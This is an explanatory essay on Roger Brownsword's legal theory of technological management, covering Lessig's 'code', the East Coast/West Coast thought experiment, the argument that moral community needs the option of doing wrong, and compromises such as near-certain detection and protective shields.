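# Roger Brownsword on moral community and technological control

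## Two ways to regulate: rules and technological design

Roger Brownsword is a British legal scholar and a professor at King's College London and Bournemouth University. He writes about what happens to law when regulators can control conduct by technical means. In *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986), he and Deryck Beyleveld argued against the view that law is merely the rules of the powerful. For about twenty years he has warned that if regulators make wrongdoing impossible, people lose the chance to do the right thing for the right reason, and that a moral community may not survive without that chance.

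A regulator who wants to stop some kind of conduct can forbid it and punish those who do it anyway, or change the surroundings so that nobody can do it. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, illustrates the choice with the example of Gatwick airport, near London, which closed for two days before Christmas 2018 after somebody sighted an unauthorised drone. Some people called for better rules, and the government promised the police new powers and a no-fly zone of three miles around airports. Others wanted a device that would make it impossible in practice to fly a drone near an airport. Both groups wanted to keep drones away from airports, and Brownsword's work is about what difference the choice of method makes.

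### Lessig's password

Brownsword came to the idea that design can regulate behaviour as law does through Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who wrote about the early internet. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) lists four constraints on behaviour. Law threatens punishment after the event. Social norms do the same, but neighbours and colleagues impose the penalty. Markets constrain people through price. Lessig calls the fourth constraint architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it, including the parts that others built. For example, a wall blocks the view, and a library without a ramp keeps out a reader in a wheelchair. The online counterpart of architecture is code, the software and hardware that make up cyberspace.

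Code differs from law in how it gets its result. Suppose the owner of a computer system wants to keep out trespassers. The owner could rely on a law against trespass, and then each would-be intruder would decide whether to obey it. Or the owner could require a password. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, quotes the passage in which Lessig drew the moral, from an article of 1996. Between a legal norm and the behaviour it aims at there is always a human being who may or may not conform. With the password, that person has nothing left to decide, because anyone who wants to enter the system supplies it. Where the system works well, Lessig wrote, "there is no civil disobedience." (He made an exception for hackers.)

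Much of Lessig's work aimed to show that people choose how code is designed, though it is easily mistaken for a fact of nature. At the University of Chicago in the 1990s, anyone could plug a machine into a socket and use the internet anonymously, because the provost, a scholar of free speech, had decided that the university's network should follow the principles of the First Amendment. Harvard let only registered machines connect, and could trace what their users did. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, concludes that cyberspace "has no nature", and that governments can push its design towards more control. His concern was largely constitutional, about who chooses the architecture and which values bind them. Brownsword asked what happens to people when technology controls their behaviour and they no longer decide whether to follow a norm.

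He also extended the idea beyond software. Brownsword came to the subject from the regulation of biotechnology, and in the 2006 article he adds biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology to the regulator's means of control. His hypothetical cases include genetic engineering that removes a predisposition to violence and golf carts that satellite positioning keeps to a set path. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, credit him with extending Lessig's insight to technology throughout social life, but warn legal theorists against exaggerating how much of this is conceptually new.

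### Technological management

Brownsword settled on the name "technological management" for this kind of regulation. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) defines it as the use of measures, typically "the design of products or places, or the automation of processes", to exclude either actions that would otherwise be subject only to rules or the human beings who would otherwise take part in the regulated activity. The essay's title refers to the centenary of *The Concept of Law* (1961), in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart analysed law as a system of rules.

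Cars offer examples of excluding an act and of excluding a person. Brownsword (2005), in *Code, control, and choice*, mentions the alco-lock, which excludes an act by stopping a car from starting if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. A fully automatic car would make the alco-lock redundant by excluding the driver. Including the exclusion of people in the definition widens the subject considerably, since a firm may replace people with machines for reasons unrelated to misconduct. Brownsword expects regulators to turn to technological management for health and safety and environmental protection as well as crime control.

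Brownsword forecasts that by 2061 technological management will exist alongside legal, moral and social norms. Lucy (2022), in *The Death of Law*, builds on Brownsword and goes further, predicting that modern law's distinctive way of judging people, by general standards that apply to everyone alike, will have disappeared by then.

Brownsword also changed his mind about who counts as a regulator. In 2005 he confined the word to governmental bodies, whether local, national or international, and left out corporations, professions and pressure groups. He knew that other theorists would find this narrow, but explained that he was leaving out some detail to make the overall picture clearer. By 2015 his definition of regulation included private sources too. The change matters in practice because, as Lucy points out, carmakers could enforce a speed limit themselves, without a vote by any legislature.

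### The two coasts

The 2005 article starts from the idea, found in the literature on "smart regulation", that regulators should mix their instruments because simple commands often fail. Brownsword remarks that the criminal law tends to be better at defining crime into existence than at defining it out of existence. A sensible regulator therefore also draws on self-regulation, consumer pressure and market incentives, and from that point of view code looks like one more instrument. Brownsword uses his thought experiment to ask whether code is a different kind of instrument.

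Brownsword imagines two societies. The East Coast model resembles how modern states work: regulators use legal commands, social and peer pressure, and adjustments to markets, and people can still disobey. In the West Coast model, regulators handle every risk by technological design, and people cannot disobey. The labels adapt a quip by Lessig, who called legislators' statutes "East Coast code" and programmers' software "West Coast code". No actual place fits the second model, which Brownsword calls "purely ideal-typical".

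The East Coast regulator adopts and declares a position, monitors how people respond and presses them to comply, and takes enforcement steps against those who do not. The West Coast regulator builds an environment, or builds controls into the people themselves, so that the required pattern of behaviour results. He then checks whether the system is working and repairs it if it is not. Lucy quotes both lists and applies them to speeding. A rule-maker publishes a limit and the penalties and finds some way of catching offenders, while a designer arranges for cars that cannot exceed the limit.

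The two lists differ most at the beginning and the end. The designer doesn't need to declare anything, and regulatees, the people whose conduct the regulator wants to steer, may not even know there was a problem to solve. Some designs are obvious, and Brownsword cites Lessig's remark that nobody takes a speed bump for an accident, but the bump would slow drivers down whether or not they understood it. The rule-maker's last task concerns a person who has done wrong, whereas the designer's is maintenance, because the West Coast pattern fails when something breaks, not when someone disobeys.

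Technological design bypasses what Brownsword calls practical reason, the capacity to weigh reasons for acting and to act on them. East Coast regulators appeal to this capacity at every stage, with varying success. Even enforcement leaves room for it. Brownsword observes in a note that inspectors are often lenient with firms that seem willing to comply and strict with those that seem determined to evade the rules, so a firm's conduct affects how they treat it. He also cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that modern law requires only outward conformity but must leave people free to conform out of respect for the law.

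In another note, Brownsword distinguishes three terms. "Law", strictly speaking, would be the moral ideal of regulation, an idea from his earlier work with Beyleveld. "Regulation" would be any strategy for channelling conduct that engages practical reason, and "code" any strategy that bypasses it. (Elsewhere, as in the 2015 essay, he uses "regulation" broadly enough to include code.) On this scheme, the division that matters is between code and everything else. A fine, a tax and a neighbour's frown are very different, and some are crude, but each leaves a person with something to think about, whereas a locked door does not, at least on the question of whether to go in. Two decades later, in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) draws much the same line between governance by rules and governance by tools, and sees no need to worry about whether code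 is really "law".

The line between rules and technological design is not always sharp in practice. Lessig's hackers get past passwords, and Brownsword acknowledges that people also write their own code to escape regulation. Lucy treats the two approaches as different points on a spectrum. The thought experiment still works, because it needs only a clear case at the far end, but a verdict on the West Coast does not automatically apply to a speed bump.

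### A West Coast run by saints

Brownsword stipulates that West Coast regulators always act with good moral intentions and build in compliance with whatever moral code the person choosing between the coasts names. A utilitarian gets a society that always maximises welfare, and a believer in individual rights gets one in which nobody violates them. This rules out an objection most readers will have to the West Coast. A government that could make disobedience impossible could also make resistance impossible, and that seems reason enough to refuse it the power.

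The stipulation removes from the comparison both tyranny and the complaint that the regulators have the wrong values. The chooser gets exactly the conduct that she herself thinks right. Brownsword later admitted that he had portrayed her own East Coast ungenerously, as a place where regulators struggle with crime and little seems to work. If she still hesitates to move west, fear of abuse cannot justify her hesitation. The remaining ground for it is the difference in how right conduct comes about.

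Brownsword himself identified a flaw in this assumption in his 2006 sequel. Different people will name different moral codes, and one society cannot follow all of them. He therefore assumed only that regulators always try to follow their best understanding of what morality requires. This still excludes malice but allows honest error, which matters for the argument about why people should keep the option of doing wrong.

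Even with the stronger assumption, Brownsword could not decide. He ends the 2005 article by tracing the difficulty to two visions of human progress. In the first, which fits the West Coast approach, science and technology let rational people build a reasonable society, and technical achievement brings abundance, freedom and happiness. Scarcity and disorder are problems to minimise by whatever method is most effective. The second vision, which fits the East Coast approach, is Kantian. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that a person is free when she acts on a moral law she gives herself. In this vision, how people face adversity is what ultimately matters, and progress is the growth of moral will.

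Brownsword was drawn to both approaches. He wrote that rejecting a system that guarantees full compliance with properly considerate conduct "seems perverse", and he did not see how one could do it with a clear conscience. Yet "there is a sense that the West Coast is a place to avoid." He wondered whether this sense was more than a lawyer's or a moralist's instinct for self-preservation, and answered only "perhaps". A year later he suspected another cause, that he may never have quite believed his own assumption that regulators would always behave like saints. He tried again to believe it, but reported that he still felt the resistance.

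This is rather weak evidence. People who have lived under real governments may still be suspicious of power even when told to set that suspicion aside, and they cannot tell from a feeling of reluctance alone what is causing it. The thought experiment does show that a reasoned objection would have to explain what is wrong with a society in which everybody does as they should.

### Tien's payphones

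Brownsword added a final footnote for readers as undecided as he was. While his article was in press, a colleague had pointed him to *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2004), in which Lee Tien expressed very similar reservations. Tien was a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online.

Tien's central example is a neighbourhood where drug dealers use coin-operated payphones because nobody can trace the calls to their homes. Removing the phones takes away an option from the dealers, and from everyone else who needed a phone, without imposing any new duty or penalty. Tien argues that an ordinary legal rule influences a person's preferences among the available options and treats that person as someone who chooses, whereas removing the phones changes the options themselves and treats the dealer as someone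 to manipulate.

He then says that legal rules have "careers": legislators make them more or less in public, police and prosecutors use discretion in applying them, and a rule that people find unjust may provoke an outcry and be repealed. The missing payphones have no such career, because a visitor who cannot find one sees a nuisance and does not know there was a policy to object to. People can still defeat the measure by going to another neighbourhood or buying a disposable mobile phone, but they have no rule to break openly in protest. Tien calls the result a loss of moral agency.

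He also fears for rights. The US Supreme Court extended legal privacy to calls from a phone booth partly because the caller had shut the door behind him. Tien suggests that if the government had persuaded phone companies to build booths without doors, callers might never have come to expect the privacy that the Court protected.

Brownsword was reassured that the same worry appeared in two papers, one written in Britain from a background in biotechnology and the other in the United States from a background in information technology. He thought this made it unlikely to be peculiar to one place or field. The point has some force, but both men had started from Lessig's work, so the papers were not entirely independent.

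They also disagree about secrecy. Much of Tien's concern is that people cannot see that anyone is regulating them, and a government could partly address this by announcing what it had designed and why. Brownsword considered that remedy for West Coast regulation in 2006. He acknowledged that regulators could tell everyone exactly how the system worked, but argued that this would not give people a say in the standards or a choice about whether to meet them.

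## Why a moral community needs the option of doing wrong

Brownsword opens his 2006 article with a scene from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962) to explain why people should have a choice about meeting moral standards. Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes Ludovico's Technique, a course of aversion therapy that leaves him unable to hurt anyone. The prison chaplain accepts that Alex has stopped being a wrongdoer, but objects that he has also stopped being "a creature capable of moral choice". Dr Brodsky, who pioneered the treatment, answers that he cares only about cutting crime.

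Brownsword broadly agrees with the chaplain but thinks he goes too far. The chaplain would say that it is better for Alex to choose wrong than for doctors to condition him to do right. Brownsword thinks this puts the chance to lead a moral life above the chance to live at all, which Alex's victims stand to lose. He makes a weaker claim instead, that choosing to do right for the right reason is better than doing right through conditioning. On this view, a man who leaves a stranger's wallet alone because he thinks theft is wrong does better than a man whom doctors have made unable to steal, but it doesn't follow that a thief does better too.

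A person capable of moral choice does what morality requires for the right reason. She does it because she accepts that her actions should follow her moral judgments, not out of fear or self-interest.

Brownsword sees that a difficulty remains even after the chaplain's view is corrected. A society cannot give people the chance to choose right without also leaving them free to choose wrong, and some of them will. A society that follows the corrected view therefore accepts some injuries it could have prevented.

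### The argument in five steps

Brownsword does not number his steps, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. A moral community needs members who do what is right because they judge it right.
2. To do right for that reason, a person must choose to do it.
3. A person can choose to do right only if she could also do wrong.
4. Complete technological management makes it impossible to do wrong.
5. Complete technological management therefore removes something that a moral community needs.

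The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and premise 1 is close to a definition. A moral community, in Brownsword's sense, is a group whose members debate what they owe one another and try to act on their answers because they judge them right. Merely behaving well is not enough. Members need not always succeed, since Brownsword writes of an "aspirant" moral community in *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution*. A definition is hard to refute, but critics can ask why such a community is worth having, and several of the objections to Brownsword take this form.

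In Brownsword's account, moral life involves choice at three levels. People choose to aspire to a moral life, take part in setting their community's standards, and choose to follow those standards when other considerations pull the other way. West Coast regulation denies all of these choices to the people it regulates. Real arrangements may remove only one. A dictator who governs by published rules gives people no say in the standards but leaves them to decide whether to comply. Voters who approve a speed limiter for every car help set the standard but give up the choice of whether to comply. On Brownsword's account, both groups miss some part of moral life.

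Brownsword connects these choices with human dignity. He thinks people express their dignity by doing the right thing for the right reason, whereas many others use the word for a status that everyone has, whatever they do. On his view, a society that takes away the choice denies people dignity even if it keeps them safe and well. In his chapter *Human Dignity, Human Rights, and Simply Trying to Do the Right Thing*, he names two threats to dignity in modern regulation: a risk-management mentality that pushes moral considerations to the margin, and so much reliance on technology that people have no opportunity to express their dignity. In a lecture reported in SCL's *Regulating Technologies* (2009), he similarly warned that as motives become prudential instead of moral, "we risk demeaning ourselves".

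The appeal to dignity names the loss but doesn't explain why avoiding it should take priority over other aims. Brownsword concedes that it is not clear why the opportunity to lead an authentic moral life should come before physical well-being or respect for property.

### Must wrong be possible?

Premise 3 is easier to challenge than Brownsword allows. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he has longed to see. He wakes and gladly stays, unaware that the door is locked. He could not have left, but he stays because he wants to. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used similar cases to argue that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. A driver might likewise go slowly out of concern for the children on the street, in a car that, unknown to her, cannot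 go any faster. She seems to do the right thing for the right reason.

If so, technological management does not always prevent moral action. But it does remove the driver's chances to find out how strong her concern was, and perhaps also the practice by which people develop such concern. Brownsword considers whether West Coast regulators could let people test their virtue in a virtual environment, and replies that this could never match the real thing. He suggests that people must really be able to do wrong to develop moral virtue.

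That is a claim about how people learn, and he presents it as an assumption. It is plausible for children, who learn not to hit partly by being able to hit. It is much less obvious that adults still need the opportunity to do wrong, or that they need it for murder as well as for petty theft.

### Life before the moral life

Brownsword concedes the most natural objection, that victims of wrongdoing suffer so that other people can have moral choices. "Before there can be a moral life, there has to be life," he writes. Anyone Alex kills loses every choice, including moral ones, so even a person who valued only moral choice would have a reason to stop him.

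Brownsword makes the two societies equally safe to see what else favours the East Coast. He now supposes that nearly everyone there, though free to disobey, does right for the right reason, and that the authorities deal well with the few who don't. In this case he prefers the East Coast for two reasons. Its regulators and regulatees still debate the standards together, whereas on the West Coast an elite debates them and everyone else behaves as designed. East Coasters also know what it is to do wrong, and see in themselves a developed capacity to do right.

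Brownsword acknowledges that this comparison settles little. In two such safe societies, he says, people would mostly be occupied with "getting a life", and morality would slip into the background on both coasts. The improved East Coast is also not available to anyone. Actual societies have to decide whether to make themselves safer with technology or by working on virtue, and he asks whether it is sensible "to prefer morality to mortality". His comparison supports the view that moral choice has enough value to decide between two equally safe societies, but it doesn't show how much injury people should accept to keep that choice.

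### An end or a means?

Suppose doing right for the right reason is valuable for its results, because people who respect one another create a safe setting in which everyone can pursue their own plans. Then a regulator who can create that setting more effectively through technological design should do so, and the chaplain has no grounds to object.

The moral life might instead be good in itself. Brownsword quotes the critic Terry Eagleton, who compares being human to playing snooker because people have to get good at both, and who regards success at being human as its own reward. Brownsword fears that people who do not already share this view will find it mystical. The East Coasters would persuade only those who already agreed with them, and their way of life would be one preference among others.

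Brownsword looks for a solution in *Reason and Morality* (1978), in which the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tries to derive moral duties from the bare fact that people act for purposes. Gewirth calls anyone who does so an agent. A woman who wants to open a bakery, for example, must either accept that she ought to pursue whatever that requires or give up the idea. Most of what she needs, such as an oven, is specific to her plan. But some conditions, such as life and a basic level of well-being and freedom, are necessary for pursuing any purpose, so she cannot regard them as optional, whatever she wants.

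She must therefore hold that other people ought not to take these conditions from her, which for Gewirth means she must claim a right to them. She claims this right only because she is an agent. Every other agent has the same ground, so she would contradict herself if she claimed the right and denied it to them. She must accept a duty to respect in others what she needs for herself. Gewirth calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

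If Brownsword is right, he can answer both sides of the dilemma. An agent who does the right thing for the right reason maintains her integrity as a rational being. Reason requires this of every agent, so it is more than a local preference. It is also not a technique for producing safety, so a better technique can't replace it.

Brownsword calls Gewirth's argument "complex and contested". His co-author Deryck Beyleveld published a book-length defence of it in 1991. Sceptics tend to object to two steps. First, the baker's need for freedom doesn't obviously give her a right to it. Second, an egoist might agree that her neighbour has as much reason to guard his freedom as she has to guard hers, but conclude only that they should each look after themselves.

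Even if sound, the argument would show that the baker must respect other agents, but it would not by itself show that her community must leave her able to violate their rights. Those rights also give Alex's victims a claim to protection, which a regulator could cite as a reason to make violence impossible. Brownsword still has to explain why it matters that people act on the principle when technology could make them conform to it. He acknowledges that this needs more work.

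### If regulators knew all the answers

Brownsword uses a distinction that he and Beyleveld drew in 1986 between act morality and agent morality. Conduct satisfies act morality if it matches what morality requires, whatever the person's reasons. To satisfy agent morality, a person must act on a sincere moral judgment. A shopkeeper whose till counts out the correct change satisfies act morality without having to think about honesty. Another, who tries to be fair but miscounts, satisfies agent morality even though her customer gets too little change.

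Design can serve act morality very well. In a note to his 2005 article, Brownsword cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's argument that genetic engineering could weaken the judgments of responsibility at the centre of agent morality without making act morality meaningless. People could still call an outcome right or wrong even when nobody deserved credit or blame for it.

At the end of the 2006 article, Brownsword leaves open whether conformity would be enough if regulators knew every moral truth. His practical reply is that nobody is morally omniscient and people disagree about what act morality requires, so it is plausible that agent morality is all anyone has in practice. Regulators should therefore be extremely cautious about using technology to stop a person from doing what she believes in good faith to be her duty. For instance, a driver taking a dying passenger to hospital may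 be a better judge of what she ought to do than the people who programmed her speed limiter.

This reply works better than his appeal to dignity because it gives even a person who cares only about right conduct a reason to leave room for dissent. But it protects fewer people than the chaplain wanted. The driver thinks she is doing her duty, whereas Alex does not think he has a duty to rough up elderly library users, and uncertainty about difficult moral questions is no reason to leave him free to do it. Regulators' fallibility is a reason to keep a choice open where people sincerely disagree, but a much weaker reason to keep open the option of doing what even the wrongdoer thinks is wrong.

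### Is this only conservatism?

Brownsword's imagined East Coasters believe in human rights and individual freedom. They oppose campaigns that invoke human dignity to prohibit surrogacy, cloning or prostitution. Yet they also invoke human dignity to resist technological control, which looks inconsistent.

Brownsword replies by separating the conditions for having any moral community from a particular community's moral views. He imagines a South Coast, whose people treat dignity as a limit on freedom and emphasise duties more than rights. They might well forbid surrogacy, while the East Coast would allow it, and both could still be moral communities. Either would contradict itself only if it claimed to be a moral community while destroying the conditions that every such community needs. This answers the charge of inconsistency, since a person can defend people's ability to make moral choices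 without taking a side on surrogacy.

A deeper version of the charge is that East Coasters cling to the moral life itself merely because they like it. Brownsword replies by returning to Gewirth. If it is irrational for an agent to reject morality, East Coasters are conservative only as far as reason requires and need not apologise.

The answer is only as good as Gewirth's argument. Without it, as Brownsword admits, valuing moral community for its own sake looks much like a deeper form of the conservatism that East Coasters condemn. That might be acceptable, since people defend friendship and democracy without first proving that reason compels everyone to value them. But Brownsword would lose the argument he wanted, one that a committed West Coaster could not simply decline.

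### Determinism and real choice

Brownsword argues that people could still make real choices even if science showed that every human action has a cause. By a real choice, he means one that the agent controls and makes for moral reasons. For example, a high wind might blow a woman over one day, and on another she might take shelter from a storm or give up her place in the shelter to a child. All of these events have causes, but she chooses to take shelter or give up her place, and she does not choose to fall. Brownsword does not think it helps to say that moral choices are uncaused, because a random event would not be her choice either.

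A determinist might still object that reasons never cause actions, or that control is an illusion and people are like clockwork toys. Brownsword finds both ideas contrary to experience, but says he does not know the answers. He calls the objection "a nuclear option" that would also damage the West Coast position, since its regulators believe they freely choose to do the right thing.

An assault, though, hurts the victim whether or not the attacker was free to refrain. A device that prevents assaults would therefore still have a point in a world without free choice, while the chaplain's complaint would lose its point. Brownsword's definition works better because it allows a choice to be both caused and real. But it also seems to fit the driver in the slow car, which is a problem for premise 3. She controls her speed within the range the car allows, and she keeps it down for moral reasons.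 By Brownsword's account, she may be making a real choice even though she could not have broken the limit.

### When only some choices disappear

Premise 4 concerns complete technological management, which no society has. A ticket barrier makes fare-dodging difficult but leaves a passenger's other moral choices as they were. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, considers whether other choices could make up for those that technology removes. He imagines technology replacing large parts of private law, with contracts that carry themselves out, digital fences that guard property, and self-driving cars that end careless driving. People might then spend their time on more fulfilling decisions. Lucy accepts this would be a clear advantage if anyone could guarantee it. He doubts it will happen, because the companies developing the technology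 have so far shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy.

Lucy uses "agency" broadly to cover knowing about the world, deliberating about it and having some control over how one acts in it. Brownsword cares more about the capacity for moral choice than about choice in general, so not every new decision would make up for a lost one. A free afternoon spent fishing would not replace a decision about whether to be honest, though an afternoon spent looking after a neighbour might.

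Small losses of moral choice could also add up without anyone intending it. Karen Yeung, a scholar of regulation, co-edited *Regulating Technologies* with Brownsword and contributed the chapter *Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design* (2008). In later work she drew on the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders who each add one more animal to a shared pasture together ruin it. Similarly, a community might have good reason to adopt each of a hundred devices and still end up with too little room for moral choice. This makes the worry relevant to real societies, but it also raises the difficult question of how much room is enough.

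In *Benefits, Burdens and Responsibilities*, the philosophers Duff and Marshall (2000) examine situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder by altering places and targets, for example with gates and locks. They are more concerned with civic trust than moral agency, but Brownsword cited them in 2005 for a hint of how such measures might threaten moral responsibility. He also cited the criminologist Adam Crawford, who argued that these measures build distrust into the physical environment. Using a gate to keep all teenagers out of a shopping centre means treating the honest ones as suspects, which they have reason to resent however many other chances they have to be honest. This objection therefore applies even to a single gate, whereas Brownsword's five steps apply only to a society that has closed off every opportunity to do wrong.

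## The complexion of the regulatory environment

Most real places fall somewhere between a single locked gate and the West Coast. To describe how much room each leaves for moral reasons, Brownsword starts from the signals that regulators send, which he sorts into three registers in *Lost in Translation* (2011). In the moral register, a regulator tells people that they ought to do something because it is right, or ought not to because it is wrong. In the prudential register, the regulator appeals to people's own interests, for instance by warning them about a fine. In the register of practicability, the regulator makes an action possible or impossible without using "ought", for instance by locking a door.

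The complexion of a regulatory environment is the mix of registers that people meet in a given setting. *The regulatory environment*, a chapter of Brownsword's book *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), gives the example of an airport. A passenger can break the rules against smoking or leaving a bag unattended, but she can't board her plane without following the fixed route from check-in through security. She meets several registers in half an hour, so calling the airport simply rule-governed or technological would be misleading.

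### The golf club

Brownsword uses the story of a golf club to show how the complexion of a regulatory environment can change. The club wants to keep its carts off ground they would damage. It first asks members to use the carts responsibly. When that stops working, it introduces penalties. Finally, it adopts carts that use satellite positioning and will not run on forbidden ground.

The club's aim has stayed the same, and the grass may look no different at the end. But a member who once had to consider what she owed the other members later had to consider whether she would get caught, and now has nothing to consider. The penalties may also have weakened the original appeal, because a member can treat a fine as the price of driving where she likes. Brownsword insisted in 2006 that East Coast regulators do not mean their penalties as a tax on permitted conduct and would much rather people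 obeyed, but a member can't tell that from the size of the fine.

Technology can also support a rule without replacing it. A shop might install an alarm that sounds when somebody carries out unpaid goods, which strengthens the prudential register but still leaves a thief able to run. The shop would be using technological management if it instead fitted exit doors that open only for customers who have paid, and entrance doors that stay shut to people with a poor record of honesty. Brownsword describes the change from rule to design as a translation, in which the regulator starts with a view about what people ought to do and builds a place that presents them only with what they can and cannot do.

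Brownsword tracks the whole mix because measures that are harmless individually can do harm together, as in Yeung's comparison with the overgrazed pasture. He looks in particular for two shifts, both of which occurred at the golf club. The first is from the moral register to the prudential, and the second is from both of these to practicability.

How much a device changes the complexion also depends on the law it replaces. From the mid-nineteenth century, English and American courts convicted sellers of adulterated food and owners of vehicles without working lights, without proof that they had meant harm. Brownsword regards such offences as mostly a tax on business. If a factory replaces a safety rule of this kind with a machine that cannot injure anyone, little moral signal is lost, because the rule carried little. Much more would be lost if a device replaced the law of murder.

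The idea of complexion has limits as a measure. Registers classify the signals regulators send, but people may respond for other reasons. Some obey a moral prohibition out of fear, and a considerate golfer may protect the greens for the other members' sake even after the club has threatened to fine her. There is also no obvious way to add up individual controls into an overall complexion, since a hundred ticket barriers might matter less than one device that made lying impossible.

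The complexion can also shift back. Brownsword borrows an example from the American legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, the Dutch town of Drachten, which removed its traffic signs, parking meters and marked parking spaces. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians became more responsible and communicated more with one another. Zittrain attributes this to uncompelled goodwill. He may be right, but drivers at an unmarked junction also have a selfish reason to look carefully, which is to avoid a crash. Drachten is therefore better evidence that people can manage without detailed rules than that they were acting on moral reasons.

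### Near-certain detection

In his 2006 article, Brownsword looks for a "mid-West", a way to make the East Coast safer without giving up what its people value. He notes that regulators can use technology before an offence to prevent it, during the offence to identify and catch the offender, or afterwards to stop him from reoffending. The most cautious compromise he considers allows technology only for detection and enforcement, so regulators don't design out crime or subject offenders to anything like Ludovico's Technique. But if the technology is good enough, the authorities catch and punish Alex every time he offends, so his choice is to "obey or pay".

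This seems to preserve the choice to do wrong. Brownsword objects that it distorts the choice, because people who are certain to be punished if they do wrong will comply out of fear.

Suppose speeding on a certain road is worth £20 to a driver in saved time, and the fine is £100. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is £5, so a driver gains £15 on average by speeding. A driver who keeps to the limit anyway probably has another motive, such as concern for pedestrians. If the chance of detection is 95%, the expected fine is £95, so a driver loses £75 on average by speeding. Selfish and moral drivers then both have reason to keep to the limit, and an observer can't tell them apart by how they drive.

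In this example, the selfish driver slows down once the chance of detection passes 20%, where the expected fine equals the £20 gain. Detection can therefore be far from certain and still hide the difference between the drivers. A heavier penalty would hide it too. With detection still at 5%, a £500 fine has an expected cost of £25, enough to slow the selfish driver down. If Brownsword's objection is sound, it counts against harsh sentences as well as cameras.

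The moral driver, like the driver whose car could not go any faster, may still be slowing down for the right reason. Brownsword makes the stronger claim that an overwhelming threat will dominate people's reasoning, so that most of them do the right thing for the wrong reason. He offers no evidence for this psychological prediction beyond its plausibility. It is more plausible for a new driver, who has never had to slow down without a camera present, than for one who formed the habit years ago.

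Brownsword mentions the Ring of Gyges, a story in Plato's *Republic* about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Brownsword says that moral reason comes into its own when there is no risk of detection. The story only partly helps his case, because removing that risk reveals who has moral motives but may also show that few people do. Plato's shepherd uses the ring to seduce the queen and kill the king, and the character who tells the story takes it to show that people are just only because they fear the consequences of injustice.

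A defender of near-certain detection could reply that plenty of East Coasters already obey only because they fear punishment, so better cameras would strengthen the threat without changing its kind. Brownsword answers, on behalf of those who hope the community will improve morally, that a low risk of punishment leaves some room for moral reasons to affect what people do, while an overwhelming risk makes that improvement nearly impossible.

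Brownsword also has two objections to how little the scheme prevents. Under near-certain detection, Alex faces the same choice over murder as over petty mischief, to obey or be punished, although no punishment can make up for a lost life. Brownsword imagines how Alex's reformers would feel if, after they had finally set him on the right road, another young thug chose Alex as his first victim. The scheme also keeps offering a hopeless repeat offender the choice to obey, long after he has shown that he doesn't take it seriously. So Brownsword thinks this compromise uses too much technology to catch people and too little to stop the worst offenders.

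### Preventing only the gravest crimes

The next compromise puts safety first. Regulators may design out only conduct that poses the most serious threats to people's basic interests. If the community is convinced that an act is wrong beyond debate, the measure may even be permanent and biological. For lesser offences, surveillance must not be unduly intrusive, so offenders have some chance of escaping punishment. They undergo treatment only if they give informed consent. Alex can still commit minor offences but can't seriously hurt anyone.

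Critics could complain that the line between grave and minor crimes is blurred, or that a repeat offender's consent may not be properly informed. Brownsword thinks another objection is far more serious. People can pursue their own plans only if others respect their basic interests, including their lives and bodily safety. Doing right for the right reason means understanding this and acting on it. The compromise would therefore leave people moral choices about minor matters such as noise and litter, but remove them where the reasons for restraint are strongest.

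Brownsword briefly considers reversing the scheme. Regulators could design out minor nuisances, such as those covered by Britain's anti-social behaviour orders, and leave serious crime as the setting in which people learn virtue. He thinks the idea deserves more thought but doubts that East Coasters would find it sensible. Their likely reaction is a problem for his objection. If people must remain able to commit the gravest wrongs so that they can learn from them, the reversed scheme ought to be attractive, but hardly anyone would want to live under it.

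The objection also overstates how much of serious morality concerns violence. A man who can't stab anyone can still abandon his children, betray a friend to a hostile government or walk past someone who is drowning. These choices have grave consequences, and choosing well takes the same respect for other people's basic interests as refraining from violence does. Regulators would have to design out much more than assault and murder before people could practise only on minor moral choices, such as whether to drop litter.

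### Shields

Brownsword's last compromise protects the victim without restricting the attacker. He imagines that nanotechnology produces a light, non-removable flak jacket, so that anyone who attacks the wearer feels as if he has hit a brick wall. Alex remains free to choose wrong at every level of seriousness, but he can hurt only himself.

Brownsword finds this more attractive than disabling Alex, but suspects that it fails too. An attack that can't cause real harm is wrong in a weaker sense, and he again assumes that people learn virtue only where they can do real wrong.

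Whether that is so depends on what Alex knows. If he thinks his victim is unprotected and tries to kill her, he has made a murderous choice and has something to repent of, and the criminal law would punish the attempt even though she is unhurt. But once everyone wears a shield and knows it, punching someone means about as much as punching a wall, and Brownsword's objection applies fully. Shields could therefore preserve moral choice only while they were rare or secret, and secret shields would not suit a community that wants to debate its standards openly very well.

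Brownsword called the result a stalemate. East Coasters want the safety that prevention offers, but they also want people to learn why others deserve respect.

### Foundational conditions

In the 2019 book, Brownsword limits the worry about complexion to measures that govern how people deal with one another in a viable community. He does not extend it to measures that protect the foundational conditions (which he also calls the generic conditions or the commons), which any human community needs before its members can choose and act at all. For example, he says that if rules cannot keep humanity within the planet's ecological limits, geo-engineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the Earth's systems, might be the answer. It would be odd to refuse it because people ought to save the climate for the right reason, since if they fail, there may be no community left in which people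 can act for any reason.

Brownsword divides the foundational conditions into three groups. The first is what human beings need to stay alive, such as oxygen, food, water, shelter, and protection against disease and assault. The second is what they need to be agents with plans of their own. They must be able to choose their goals, follow rules and form a sense of who they are, and they need enough trust in others and enough predictability to plan ahead. The third is what they need to develop and exercise moral judgment, whichever moral views they come to hold.

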